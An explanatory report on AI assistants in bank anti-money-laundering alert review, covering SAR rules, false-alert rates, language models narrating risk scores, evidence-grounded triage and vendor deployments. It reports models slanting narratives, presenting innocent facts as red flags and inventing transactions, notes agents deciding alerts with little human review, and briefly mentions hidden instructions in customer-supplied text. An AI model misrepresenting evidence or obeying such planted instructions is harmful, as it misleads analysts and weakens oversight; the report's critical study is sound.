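# AI assistants in transaction monitoring: human judgement and automated decisions in anti-money-laundering investigations

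## What happens to a transaction alert, and where does an AI assistant come in?

Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. It usually involves a bank account, so governments require banks to watch for it. In the United States, this duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its later amendments. Banks do this mainly through transaction monitoring, in which software uses rules or statistical models to check customers' payments for signs of laundering or other financial crime. When the software finds something, it raises an alert, a notice that a customer or transaction needs review. An analyst then decides the alert's outcome, called its disposition, by closing it, escalating it, or starting the process that leads to a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to the authorities.

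American financial institutions filed 2,751,694 suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 2019 with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020). Many more alerts led to no report. Banks have begun to hand part of the reviewing to AI assistants, which use a language model to gather evidence, write summaries or recommend dispositions inside the analyst's tool.

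### One alert, from trigger to disposition

A hypothetical café normally deposits about $20,000 in cash a month, in eight deposits of roughly $2,500. In June it deposits $40,000, in five deposits of about $8,000. The increase may have an innocent cause, such as a new terrace or a street festival, or someone may be mixing criminal cash with the café's sales. The size of the deposits could also be a sign of "structuring", which means splitting a sum to stay under the $10,000 threshold above which American banks must report cash transactions. Structuring is itself illegal.

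A simple rule could catch this. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, gives the example of a filter for cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, and all five June deposits fall in that range. A statistical model could also catch it by comparing the café with its own history or with other cafés. Many banks use both. For *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues interviewed staff at three large Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. One bank ran its rules alongside a model that filtered out probable noise, a model that scored customers for suspicion and an anomaly detector.

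The alert goes first to an analyst at triage, which banks call Level 1. For the café, that analyst might open:

- the flagged deposits, with dates, branches and the name of whoever paid them in;
- a year or more of account history, to see whether last June looked the same;
- the card takings, since a café with twice the customers should see more card payments too;
- the outgoing payments, which might show extra milk and wages, or a transfer abroad two days after each deposit;
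- the due diligence file, where the bank recorded the owners, the business and the turnover it expected;
- earlier alerts and SARs on the café and on its owners' other accounts;
- news and the open web.

Several of these records go into the risk profile, which describes the customer's expected behaviour, history and risk factors. The analyst judges the alert against this profile.

If last summer looked the same and the card takings rose in step, the analyst closes the alert. If not, the case moves to a Level 2 analyst, who investigates in more depth and recommends whether to file. One person or a committee then makes the final decision, and quality assurance staff later recheck a sample of the work. EY (2018) surveyed bank compliance leaders, mostly about European operations, and found that most investigators (67%) did first reviews, while 22% did second-level investigations, 7% worked on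 filings and 4% worked on quality assurance.

American banks have 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if they cannot identify a suspect. That period starts when a review gives the bank knowledge of, or reason to suspect, reportable activity, not when the alert fires. The speed of triage therefore affects how soon the authorities hear of a case, but usually not whether the bank files on time.

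### What counts as suspicion

The analyst has to decide whether there is reason to suspect the café, not establish whether it launders money. Under US rules, a bank must file a report when a transaction of $5,000 or more passes through it and it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the transaction may involve money laundering or another crime, is designed to evade the reporting rules, or either has no apparent lawful purpose or does not fit the customer. The third ground applies only if the bank has examined the available facts and knows of no reasonable explanation. Other countries word their rules differently.

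"Reason to suspect" means that a bank cannot excuse itself by failing to think about facts it already holds. The part about reasonable explanations leads analysts to ask, day to day, whether activity like the café's in June makes sense given what the bank knows about the customer. They don't have to prove a crime. FFIEC leaves the investigation of crimes to law enforcement and calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment".

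Deciding whether to report the café's deposits takes judgement. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with four banking agencies, states in its answer on structuring that cash transactions at or near $10,000 do not by themselves oblige a bank to file a report. Five deposits of $8,000 are therefore not enough on their own. They probably are enough if the business used to bank its takings in small amounts and its card sales stayed flat, though two competent analysts could still disagree.

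FFIEC had advised banks to document each decision not to file a suspicious activity report. In the same 2025 guidance, FinCEN says that banks don't have to do this, and that a short statement is usually enough if they choose to keep a record. If an AI assistant drafted that statement, anyone who later wants to check the decision to close the alert will have to go back to the underlying records.

### Why the bank rarely learns whether it was right

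After filing a suspicious activity report (SAR), a bank usually hears nothing. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study of 19 US banks by their trade association, the Bank Policy Institute, found that law enforcement asked questions about a median of 4% of SARs at the banks that kept count. *Testimony of Greg Baer*, a banking lobby statement to the Senate in January 2018, put the share with any follow-up at under 10%. Both figures come from an industry that wants lighter rules.

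They are also poor measures of whether a report was right. A question from the police does not confirm the suspicion, and an investigator can find a SAR in the database and use it without telling the bank, so silence does not refute it either. FinCEN reports that its data was searched 63.9 million times in a year and that 90% of the law enforcement officials it surveyed value the data. Cato Institute (2026), a think tank, is hostile to the whole regime, but it is right to object that such a survey shows nothing of substance about how officials use the reports.

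Supervisors and banks can judge only the document. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* describes a working definition of quality that consists of clear writing, a narrative that covers who, what, where and why, and correctly ticked boxes. A language model can do well on all three criteria whether or not the customer should have been reported.

There is even less evidence about whether an alert was rightly closed, because nobody outside the bank knows it existed. A wrong closure, where the activity should have been reported, comes to light only if a later alert, a newspaper, a police inquiry or the bank's own sampling draws attention back to the customer. So when a bank tests an assistant on old alerts, the "correct" answers are usually just the decisions earlier analysts made. High agreement shows that the assistant resembles those analysts, who may also have been wrong about the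 café.

### How many alerts are false?

The usual estimate is that 90 to 95% of alerts are false, meaning that the activity turns out not to need a report. The Paypers (2026), a payments news site, repeated this estimate in October 2026 and credited the research firm Datos Insights (2023). Furst (2017) had already given the same range in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on a software vendor's blog, and credited a report by the accounting firm PwC. The estimate therefore goes back at least to PwC, but the sentence citing it there gives no sample, period or definition of "false". Later figures tend to be higher. Retail Banker International gives 95 to 98%. Nie, Liu and Wang (2025), in *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems*, write that the rate for rule-based systems often exceeded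 95%, but their review has no alert data of its own to support the figure.

Actual counts of how many alerts lead to SARs vary widely. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute study reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 SARs, or roughly 4 SARs per 100 alerts. The ratio is approximate because one SAR can draw on several alerts and some SARs start with a tip from an employee. In EY's survey, the share of alerts that ended in a SAR averaged 14% in retail banking, 6% in corporate banking, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in markets businesses. The lowest of these rates comes from a large community bank that reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, opened 60 investigations and filed nine SARs. Napier AI, a software vendor, attributes this case to the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress.

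If "false" means "ended without a SAR", the share of false alerts runs from 86% to well over 99%, depending on the business and where the bank sets its thresholds. "90 to 95%" is fair as a round number for a large mixed bank, but only as that. It also combines different kinds of alert. In EY's retail group, about 9% of alerts were worth investigating although nobody filed a SAR in the end, and in the corporate group 15% came from data errors. A June alert on the café that took two hours to explain was arguably worth raising too.

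### Two errors with different costs

False alerts take up staff time. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* reports a Bank Policy Institute survey that found an average of 21.41 hours per SAR, against FinCEN's estimate of 1.98. Much of the gap may come from what each figure includes. Bank Policy Institute (2024) divided the total yearly hours of SAR-related staff by the number of SARs filed, so its figure includes time spent on alerts that never led to a report. Sidley's *FinCEN Looks to Financial Industry for Comment on Burden Imposed* (2020) explains that FinCEN divides the work into six stages and at that time left three of them, including the review of alerts, out of its estimate. False alerts can also harm customers, for example when a bank locks an innocent café owner out of the account.

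When a bank wrongly closes an alert, it suffers no immediate loss, but the money keeps moving, the police lack a lead, and the bank may be penalised years later. PwC's *From defective, to detection* cites the 2018 penalty order against Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New York's enforcement action against Standard Chartered. Fear of such cases pushes banks towards filing more reports. Baer (2017), in *Greg Baer Testimony*, told Congress that compliance officers have strong incentives to file "defensive" SARs that protect them if a customer later turns out to be a criminal.

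A single missed report rarely ruins a bank, though. FFIEC instructs examiners not to criticise a bank that followed a sound process and decided against filing, unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. Repeated mistakes are more dangerous. An assistant that systematically misreads a café's cash activity can make the same mistake for every similar café in the bank, whereas a tired analyst who misreads one café's activity makes one mistake. Meanwhile, the hours the assistant saves show up in the budget immediately.

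### The model that raises the alert and the model that describes it

Discussions of "AI in anti-money-laundering" often conflate two technologies. One is the detection model, which takes in numbers about payments and customers and produces a score or a flag. Its output may come with a feature attribution, a numerical estimate of how much each input raised or lowered the score. One of the Dutch banks that Kuiper and colleagues studied gave its investigators attributions calculated with SHAP, the usual method. For the café, the largest contributions might come from the ratio of June's cash to the monthly average and the number of deposits just under $10,000.

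The language model then receives the alert, perhaps the attributions, and any records the bank gives it access to. It writes an alert summary, a short text on what triggered the alert and what the records show. Nie and colleagues also put detection first, followed by text generation to support the investigator and draft the SAR.

The detection model and the language model fail in different ways. If the detection model misses the café, there is no alert to summarise. The bank may also flag the right customer but drop the case because the language model left out the flat card takings. Evidence about one model is therefore not evidence about the other. Staff at one Dutch bank told Kuiper and colleagues that their detection models had reduced both false alerts and missed cases. That is encouraging about detection, but the interviews predate language-model assistants, so they have no bearing on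 summaries.

### Four degrees of automation

How much an assistant matters depends on what the bank lets it do. Each degree of autonomy below removes one more judgement that a person used to make.

| Degree | What happens to the café's alert | Judgement that no person need make any longer |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant summarises | It describes June's deposits and the records; the analyst decides | Which records and facts matter |
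| The assistant recommends | It adds "close, seasonal trade"; the analyst confirms or overrules | The first weighing of the facts, before anyone has proposed an answer |
| The assistant closes low-risk alerts alone | It rates the alert low-risk and closes it; analysts see only the rest | Whether this particular alert deserves a person's attention |
| The assistant decides every alert | It closes the alert, or reports the café | Whether the facts amount to suspicion |

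Summarising is the degree of assistance whose risks are easiest to underrate. An analyst who opens the card takings may notice that they stayed flat, but if a summary leaves them out, the analyst has to think of checking them unprompted. Summaries save time because analysts don't open every record, so an omission like this can easily go unnoticed.

When the assistant makes a recommendation, the analyst can still disagree, but the case arrives with a suggested answer, and people tend to accept a system's output without checking it enough (automation bias). The assistant that The Paypers covered, from the banking-software company FIS, works this way, and an analyst must confirm each case before it closes.

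The idea of closing alerts without human review predates language models. In EY's late-2017 survey, 74% of respondents had invested or planned to invest in "secondary analytics", extra models that score alerts or close them automatically. People still exercise judgement under such a system, but over categories of alerts. They decide which alerts count as low risk and choose a sample of closed alerts to recheck. Budget pressure can influence where they set the low-risk threshold. The FFIEC warns banks against tailoring the volume of alerts solely to existing staffing levels, and the same temptation arises when a bank decides how many alerts a machine may close.

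When the assistant decides every alert, people only write the policy and check samples. This fits poorly with current American rules. FFIEC describes the final decision maker as an individual or a committee with authority over the filing. The duty to report depends on what the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect, but under this arrangement nobody at the bank has looked at the café.

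## How does a language model write an alert summary or risk profile, and where do errors enter?

The language model works from whatever the bank gives it, whether the assistant only summarises the café's alert or also closes it. A bank can supply a risk score with the numbers behind it and ask the model to explain the score, or it can supply customer records, such as payments and the due diligence file, and ask the model what they show. Both designs give the analyst a few tidy paragraphs, but errors enter at different points in each.

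### From a risk score to a sentence

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explains scores at OCBC, the authors' own bank in Singapore. OCBC built and runs the system to look for money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and quickly pass them on.

A detection model made of many small decision trees scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week on 280 features. Most features count or add up transactions over the past 7, 30, 90 or 180 days. Others cover the customer's age, the number of open accounts, and links to customers the bank has already reported. Analysts can investigate about 100 cases a week, so the system raises an alert only when the score passes 0.8.

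SHAP can then explain why a customer scored so high, using a method from game theory for dividing a joint payout fairly among players. A toy model might have two features, how much money arrived in the last 7 days compared with the last 180 and whether the account is new. The model's output is in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the customer is a mule. The log-odds might be −2.00 with neither feature, −1.80 with the inflows alone, −1.60 with the new account alone, and −1.12 with both. Adding the inflows first raises the figure by 0.20, and adding them after the new account raises it by 0.48. SHAP takes the average, 0.34. The same calculation gives the new account 0.54, and the two attributions add up to 0.88, the difference between −2.00 and −1.12. With 280 features the method is the same, but there are far more combinations to average.

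An attribution of +0.34 is also the example that Zhang and colleagues give, for a feature called "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum". It multiplies the odds by about 1.4. A customer at 50% would move to 58%, and one at 90% to 93%. (OCBC rescales the scores afterwards to make them better probabilities, so these percentages are only a guide.)

The system keeps the ten attributions that are largest in absolute size, whether they raised or lowered the score. For each one, the language model receives:

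- the feature's name and a plain description of it;
- the customer's value, with the median and the 90th percentile across all cases;
- the SHAP value and its direction.

It also receives the overall score and the customer's percentile. Its instructions are to use plain language, cite only these ten features and avoid speculation. In the paper's example, the +0.34 becomes "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline".

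That sentence is much easier to read, but it leaves out some information. "Sudden spike" describes the customer's ratio, which may be extreme, but the ratio's effect on the score was modest. In the toy model, about 40% of that effect also depended on the account being new. An analyst who reads only the sentence would attribute the whole effect to the inflows.

OCBC had a practical reason to accept this loss. Early versions showed analysts bar charts of the attributions, which they found slow to interpret without knowing how each feature was defined. The analysts said the narratives took less effort and drew their attention to non-financial red flags that they might not normally monitor. This feedback came from a team of three and was not backed by measured times.

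### What OCBC's tests measured

OCBC compared three open-weight language models, which a bank can run on its own hardware to keep customer data in-house. Each model wrote narratives for the same 20 alerts, and evaluators scored the narratives from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

| Measure | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.20 | 3.65 | 2.55 |
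| Plausible link to a known mule pattern | 3.50 | 3.35 | 2.75 |
| Completeness | 2.90 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
| Usable in a write-up | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2.60 |
| Seconds per alert | 5.7 | 20.2 | 40.4 |

Factual accuracy here means that the numbers and feature descriptions match the model's input. The bank chose GPT-OSS-120B, which was the most accurate and the fastest. It was less complete than Qwen, naming 2.80 red flags per case compared with Qwen's 3.35. A shorter text is likely to contain fewer mistakes but also fewer relevant facts.

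All three models exaggerated SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misread the ratio of credits to debits. A misplaced decimal point is enough to cause a tenfold error, but an attribution of 3.4 instead of 0.34 would multiply the odds by 30 rather than 1.4, raising a customer's probability from 50% to 97%.

The larger problem is that all 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so a text full of red flags was broadly right every time, and the evaluators never saw what the models write about an innocent customer. OCBC's prompt makes this gap worse because the model is instructed to explain the score with suspicious patterns or red flags, in a fixed format of flags, reasons and evidence. That format has no place for an innocent explanation, even when some of the ten attributions lowered the score.

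A study from outside anti-money-laundering suggests what may happen when a language model writes up a false alert. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain adverse decisions about credit, jobs and education from the three largest SHAP attributions. In a third of the school cases, all three attributions favoured the student. Both Mistral models then presented favourable facts as risks to justify the decision, and one narrative described students who had never failed a class as having a record of past "challenges".

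Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, found something similar in a published computer-security system in which a detector flags activity and a language model writes the attack report. They gave the language model 26 cases, 18 of them harmless, and it reported all 26 as attacks. It did the same after they removed the wording about an anomaly alert and explicitly asked for "malicious" or "benign". They used a small model, Llama 8B, instead of the system's original model, so OCBC's model may well do better. The bank could find out by adding 20 correctly closed alerts to its test.

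In live use, analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts they reviewed, up from 61% under the old rules. These rates are not directly comparable with the few SARs per hundred alerts at a large bank, because OCBC was looking for one kind of customer and "confirmed" means that an analyst judged the customer to be a mule.

OCBC added the narratives at the same time as it replaced five rule-based reports with a new detection model, so better detection could account for the whole increase. The analysts who decided whether each customer was a mule could also see the score and the list of red flags, which may have made them readier to confirm the alert. To isolate the effect of the text, the bank would have to give analysts comparable alerts from the same detection model with and without the text.

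The paper's alert volumes also seem inconsistent. It reports that monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, but also that analysts reviewed 100 cases a week over four weeks of December 2025, or 400 in total. These figures may come from different periods. At the stated rates, the old system would have yielded about 129 confirmed mules a month and the new one about 269, or 356 if the volume was 400. The paper also claims 60% "incremental adverse detection" beyond existing reviews, but it doesn't define the measure, and the figure doesn't follow from either volume. OCBC probably found more mules, but it is unclear how many more.

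### True to the score, wrong about the customer

SHAP explains a model's output but not the reasons for a customer's behaviour, and a language model that narrates SHAP values can't supply those reasons.

Suppose a similar system flags the café, mainly for the jump in cash and the deposits just under $10,000. A narrative that reports both, with the right sizes and in the right order, explains the score accurately. But suppose the café also opened a terrace in May, and its card takings doubled along with its cash. If card takings are not among the features, or rank too low to be included, the narrative will omit the fact that would justify closing the alert. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026), a paper on fraud detection, likewise objects that narratives of single predictions may leave out relevant transaction context.

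A cut-off at ten features discards much of even the information the detection model used. Across 400 OCBC customers, the 15 most influential features accounted for only about 46% of all attribution. The top ten features for an individual customer may account for a larger share of that customer's attribution, but if the customer has many small signs of innocence, the cut-off could still remove all of them.

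Some features are also poor reasons for suspicion, even if they predict well. The most influential feature in OCBC's model is the customer's age, and older customers score higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older people may be more vulnerable to recruitment as mules. That could justify a closer look, but being old is not suspicious conduct, and the language model still has to present it as a red flag.

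One of the two narratives printed in the paper describes an entity that "has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and suggests an attempt to use established accounts for illicit purposes. The 32 years may well be the customer's age, in which case the model mistook it for the age of the account and based its explanation on that error. The analyst confirmed the alert, and the customer may indeed have been a mule. A correct disposition is therefore weak evidence that the stated reasons were correct.

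People also confuse whether a factor raises or lowers risk. The paper reports that low transaction activity lowered risk scores, but in the next clause it concludes that inactive accounts are a stronger sign of a mule, which seems to be the wrong way round.

### Writing from retrieved records

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a four-stage research prototype that starts from the records.

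1. Software collects a bundle of evidence: what triggered the alert, the transactions around it, customer information, the bank's policies and similar past cases. It filters by customer, date and access rights, ranks the rest by relevance, and gives every item an identifier. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, because the model writes from documents fetched for the occasion.
2. The language model fills in a structured record with a recommendation (dismiss, monitor or escalate), a confidence level, a short rationale and next steps. Every paragraph of the rationale must cite at least one item, and the model must list supporting evidence separately from contradicting or missing evidence.
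3. A checking program confirms that the cited items exist and that amounts and dates match them. If they don't, it returns the text with a specific complaint and the model tries again.
4. The system changes a fact or removes an item, runs the case again, and compares the results.

For the café, the supporting evidence would be five deposits of about $8,000, and the contradicting evidence would include a similar rise last June. If nobody had retrieved the card takings, the record should list them as missing so that the analyst would know to look them up, which would not be clear from a list of red flags.

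The fourth stage tests whether the stated reasons affected the recommendation. If the system recommends escalating the café because of possible structuring, the test might replace the five deposits with sixteen of $2,500. The total is still $40,000, but the suspicious pattern is gone, so the recommendation should soften. If the test instead removes last June's figures from the bundle, the rationale should stop citing them and the case for dismissal should weaken. If nothing changes, the stated reasons did not affect the recommendation.

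Torres and colleagues compared a language model working without retrieval, one with retrieval and required citations, and the full system.

| Measure | No retrieval | Retrieval and citations | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited items that exist | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences whose cited items contain the names and numbers stated | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Numerical inconsistency rate | 11% | 6% | 3% |
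| Invented-policy rate | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| Appropriate response when a key item is removed | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Suspicious alerts that the system escalated | 60% | 73% | 75% |
| Escalated alerts that were suspicious | 31% | 49% | 53% |

Retrieval accounts for most of the improvement. The full system still fails the removal test about a quarter of the time. It also fails to escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts, and a well-cited summary can support closing an alert wrongly.

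These results are based on synthetic data. The main dataset's 20,000 alerts and over 16 million transactions come from a statistical model of one bank's confidential records. Torres and colleagues wrote the policy documents themselves and produced the past case notes from structured data. Real files contain contradictory notes, scanned letters and gaps, so error rates at a bank could be much higher.

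The test in the second row of the table is also weaker than it looks, because it checks whether the cited item contains the same names and numbers, not whether it supports the claim. "The café banked $40,000 in June, far more than such a business could earn" would pass if the cited record showed $40,000, even though the record contains nothing about what such a business could earn. Chaughule and colleagues observed this kind of failure in a system for monitoring cryptocurrency transactions. The language model cited regulatory clauses that did not apply, and the automatic check accepted them because it only tested for matching text.

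Removal tests also need a baseline for how often the answer changes when nothing is removed. When Chaughule and colleagues ran another published system twice on identical inputs, its suspicion grade changed for 21 of 40 cryptocurrency addresses. They again used a small model, but with that much random variation, a changed answer after removing an item would prove little. Torres and colleagues describe a test of whether answers stay stable under irrelevant changes, but their results table does not include it.

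The risk score can still influence the text when a language model works from records. In the cryptocurrency system, the model received anonymous transaction features and a risk score. Chaughule and colleagues varied the score while keeping the rest of the evidence the same. Across 76 bundles of evidence and four models, the verdict followed the score, although stronger models decided correctly when the facts were explicit. Hiding the score from the model that gave the verdict did not solve the problem, because an earlier component had received it while gathering the evidence.

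In that system, the language model's verdict had little effect on which transactions were flagged. A fixed rule on wallet scores accounted for about 94% of the flags, according to a SHAP-like method of dividing credit among the components. The language model still wrote a justification that cited regulations, and an analyst would naturally have taken it for the reason the system flagged the transaction.

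A bank can combine the two designs. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), cases with middling scores go to a language model along with their SHAP attributions, transaction details and similar past cases. For the café, the card takings could then at least appear next to the attributions. The score would be there too, with the influence that Chaughule and colleagues measured.

### The classes of error

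Most errors in a summary belong to one of a few classes, and software catches some far more easily than others.

| Error | What it might look like for the café | Can software catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A transfer abroad that no record contains | Often, if every claim must cite a record |
| Wrong magnitude or direction | "Cash rose tenfold" when it doubled | Yes, where the input has a number to compare |
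| Omission | No mention that card takings doubled too | Only if the bank has listed what every summary must cover |
| Slanted framing | "The owner claims to have opened a terrace", when the file holds the permit | Poorly |
| Stale records | Expected turnover from a file that predates the terrace | Partly, by checking dates |

Language models are more likely to invent details when cases are complex. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) reports a trial in which models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 drafted SAR narratives directly from raw case data. The drafts were reasonably good for simple cases, but when cases had several subjects and long transaction histories, the models made up interactions and transactions even when told not to add anything. Checking these drafts used up the time saved by generating them.

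Those models are old now, but newer tests have not removed the concern. In *Kierston & KierstonBench*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) simulated about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, and their financial, telephone, administrative and number-plate records. Because they had created the events, they knew the right answers, which a bank almost never does. Most of the sixteen language models they tested could not investigate from records, and named people without support in the records. Searching a whole city's records is much harder than summarising one alert, so the result applies more to assistants that investigate on their own than to those that receive a prepared bundle.

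Errors of magnitude and direction depend heavily on the model. In the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, every model reported at least 90% of the feature values correctly on every dataset. Reporting whether a feature had counted for or against the person was harder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got this right 98.6% of the time and GPT-4.1 94.4%, but the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so only 71% of the time and Ministral 14B 76%. Of the mistakes, 86% presented a favourable fact as a reason for the adverse decision.

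This seems to happen because models fall back on what usually sounds true. In data on Saudi employees, one to five years of work experience always counted in the person's favour, yet GPT-4o-mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with commitment. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) reports a related problem when language models explained their own classifications of financial data, and attributes it to associations with the feature names.

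Such errors affect some groups of customers more than others. More women than men in the Saudi data had one to five years of experience, so GPT-4o-mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men. Withholding the person's sex would not have helped, because the work history triggered the error. A bank could see the same disparity with any innocent feature that sounds suspicious, such as frequent transfers abroad by customers who support their families.

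A program can at least check the numbers and directions in a narrative. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses one language model to extract each feature's stated rank, direction and value from the narrative, then compares them with the original SHAP table and sends back any mismatch. This check should catch OCBC's tenfold exaggerations wherever the text gives a figure. OCBC responded with stricter prompts and periodic human review.

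Omissions are harder to catch because there is no false sentence to find. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) sorts errors in summaries of financial text into ten types, including swapped names, wrong numbers, lost negations and invented causes. All ten concern claims in the summary. The closest to omission is a dropped qualifier, so a summary that left out the café's card takings entirely could be marked as having no errors.

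A model can give correct reasons and still make the wrong decision about an alert. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tested models on a related task, deciding whether a name that resembles one on a sanctions list belongs to the listed person. The models usually gave correct reasons and sent far less work to second-level analysts than a fixed rule did, but they also cleared some listed people whom the rule had escalated. The author, who works at a bank, concludes that people should review the alerts a model dismisses rather than those it escalates.

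Researchers have measured slanted framing mostly outside finance. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that, on average across the models they tested, language models changed the sentiment of their source in 26.42% of cases and gave extra weight to its early parts in 10.12%. An earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), covered fewer models and reported averages of 21.86% and 5.94%, respectively.

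According to the earlier version, the researchers took 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon product reviews, and had GPT-4o-mini classify each source and its summary as positive, negative or neutral. They counted a changed label as a shift in framing. To test for emphasis on the beginning, they split each source into thirds and measured how similar the summary was to each third. They counted a summary as biased if it was more similar to the beginning than to the middle by more than a set margin.

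Most shifts were mild, and outright reversals were rare. With news interviews, 7% to 9% of summaries moved from neutral to negative, and 9% to 13% from negative to neutral. The first shift is worrying if a café is innocent, and the second if it is guilty. How often either happens with bank records is unknown, and the models were weak by current standards. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* lists among the models in the final study a version of Gemma-3-27B, the model that came last for factual accuracy at OCBC.

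Emphasis on early material could matter a good deal in an alert summary, because the trigger usually comes first in the bundle and the customer's explanation last. One remedy that Alessa and colleagues single out is to summarise the beginning, middle and end separately, each with its own share of the length, and then join the parts. A bank could do the same by type of record, so that the customer's explanation always gets a few lines.

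A model can copy its source records perfectly and still produce an error if those records are out of date. None of these studies measured how often that happens. Torres and colleagues date every item and try to exclude superseded policies, but the newest due diligence file may still be three years old. Missing data can also cause errors. OCBC fills gaps in numerical features with zero, assuming that no transaction record means no activity. If a data feed failed, the narrative could describe a busy account as dormant.

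Such mistakes last longer in a risk profile than in an alert summary, because analysts reuse the profile. If the assistant writes in the café's profile that the business normally takes $20,000 a month in cash, and the terrace has made that figure out of date, the café's takings will look suspicious every summer. An assistant that retrieves past case notes may also cite its own earlier text as evidence, unless the bank marks which notes a person wrote.

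Finally, text that a customer supplies, such as a payment reference or an uploaded invoice, can contain hidden instructions to the language model, so the bank has to treat this text as untrusted input.

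## What do banks leave to the assistant, and what to the analyst?

If a summary omits the café's card takings, whether anyone notices depends on what the bank still asks its analysts to do. Most public information about this comes from the banks and software companies themselves. The tools they describe range from some that only recommend a decision to one that issues it.

### From a confirmed closure to a 17-second decision

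In October 2026, FIS (2026) began selling its AML Investigations Agent to any US bank. An agent is an assistant that carries out several steps by itself, such as fetching records and writing them up. This one runs on Claude, a language model from Anthropic. Before gathering evidence, it compares the alert with the customer's type, history and expected behaviour. In one of FIS's examples, which could describe the café, a seasonal rise in cash deposits should look different from deposits kept just under the reporting threshold. Each statement the agent writes links to the record, document or cheque image it came from. Its output is only a recommendation, which an analyst must confirm before the case closes.

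Amalgamated Bank in New York helped to design the agent and was still deploying it in October. In a May statement, Amalgamated Bank (2026) promised that its investigators would keep full authority over decisions, including whether to file a SAR. The pilot included one other institution, the Canadian bank BMO, which FIS had also named as an early adopter, but the October release mentions only Amalgamated.

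Genpact, which runs financial-crime operations for banks, sells a similar agent that completes the first-level investigation and recommends the next step. The Australian company AMP is among the first to deploy it. The Paypers' *Genpact launches banking analyst suite for AML reviews* reports that an analyst must approve any "regulated action". Filing a SAR surely counts as one, but closing an alert less clearly does. Genpact also says that analysts remain responsible for final decisions, which suggests that they approve closures too. FIS's wording is clear on this point. Because most alerts are closed, a bank buying either product should want the approval rule for closures in writing.

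Commerzbank in Germany describes a narrower role for AI. In *AI governance in AML compliance* (Ifrim, 2026), Osman Saçarçelik, who heads the bank's anti-money-laundering standards, says that the realistic uses in risk-relevant areas are preparatory and that experts still have to verify the output. His examples are mostly regulatory research, policy drafting and similar tasks, so the interview reveals little about how the bank handles alerts.

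Starling Bank in Britain may leave the most to its assistant. The Paypers (2026) reports that Starling's agent receives an alert, investigates it, writes the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds. Starling has not disclosed how far people review these decisions, how many alerts the agent handles, or how long an investigation took before the bank introduced it. The Paypers also writes that the bank owns the model, but that Starling has not revealed whether the agent runs on a third party's language model.

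No analyst could work through the café's records in 17 seconds, so any human review must come after the agent's decision. The announcement is consistent with two kinds of review. An analyst may have to approve the decision before it takes effect, which would make Starling's arrangement close to Amalgamated's. Or someone may only recheck a sample a month later, in which case the agent is deciding every alert, the highest of the four degrees of automation.

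The missing details matter more because of Starling's history. In 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, fined the bank about €34 million for failings in its financial-crime controls. Among other things, Starling had no management information on the volume of its sanctions alerts and no formal method for testing its sanctions screening. Those failings predate the agent and concern a different kind of alert, but an outsider would also need alert volumes and test results to judge the agent.

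Some products let the bank choose how much to automate. Sigma360 sells an agent for name screening, which checks whether a customer matches someone on a watchlist or in the news. Help Net Security's *Sigma360 AI Investigator Agent reduces manual reviews* (2025) reports that the agent can either recommend an outcome or close alerts automatically. Flagright offers the same choice for transaction alerts. Its co-founder Madhu Nadig told PYMNTS (*AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock*) that its agents can prepare cases for analysts or close low-risk alerts alone, and could clear a backlog "in a matter of minutes". Banks using the same product may therefore leave different decisions to their analysts.

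Nadig suggests that banks first run the agent on old alerts and compare its results with their analysts' decisions. This is a sensible minimum, but an agent that repeats the analysts' mistakes will pass the test.

### What the analyst does with the assistant's work

At a bank where the assistant recommends a decision, the analyst starts with a finished text. For the café, the assistant might write that the cash paid in doubled to $40,000 in June, across five deposits, and recommend closing the alert as seasonal trade. The analyst can click on the $40,000 to see the deposit records, which is quicker than looking for them in another system.

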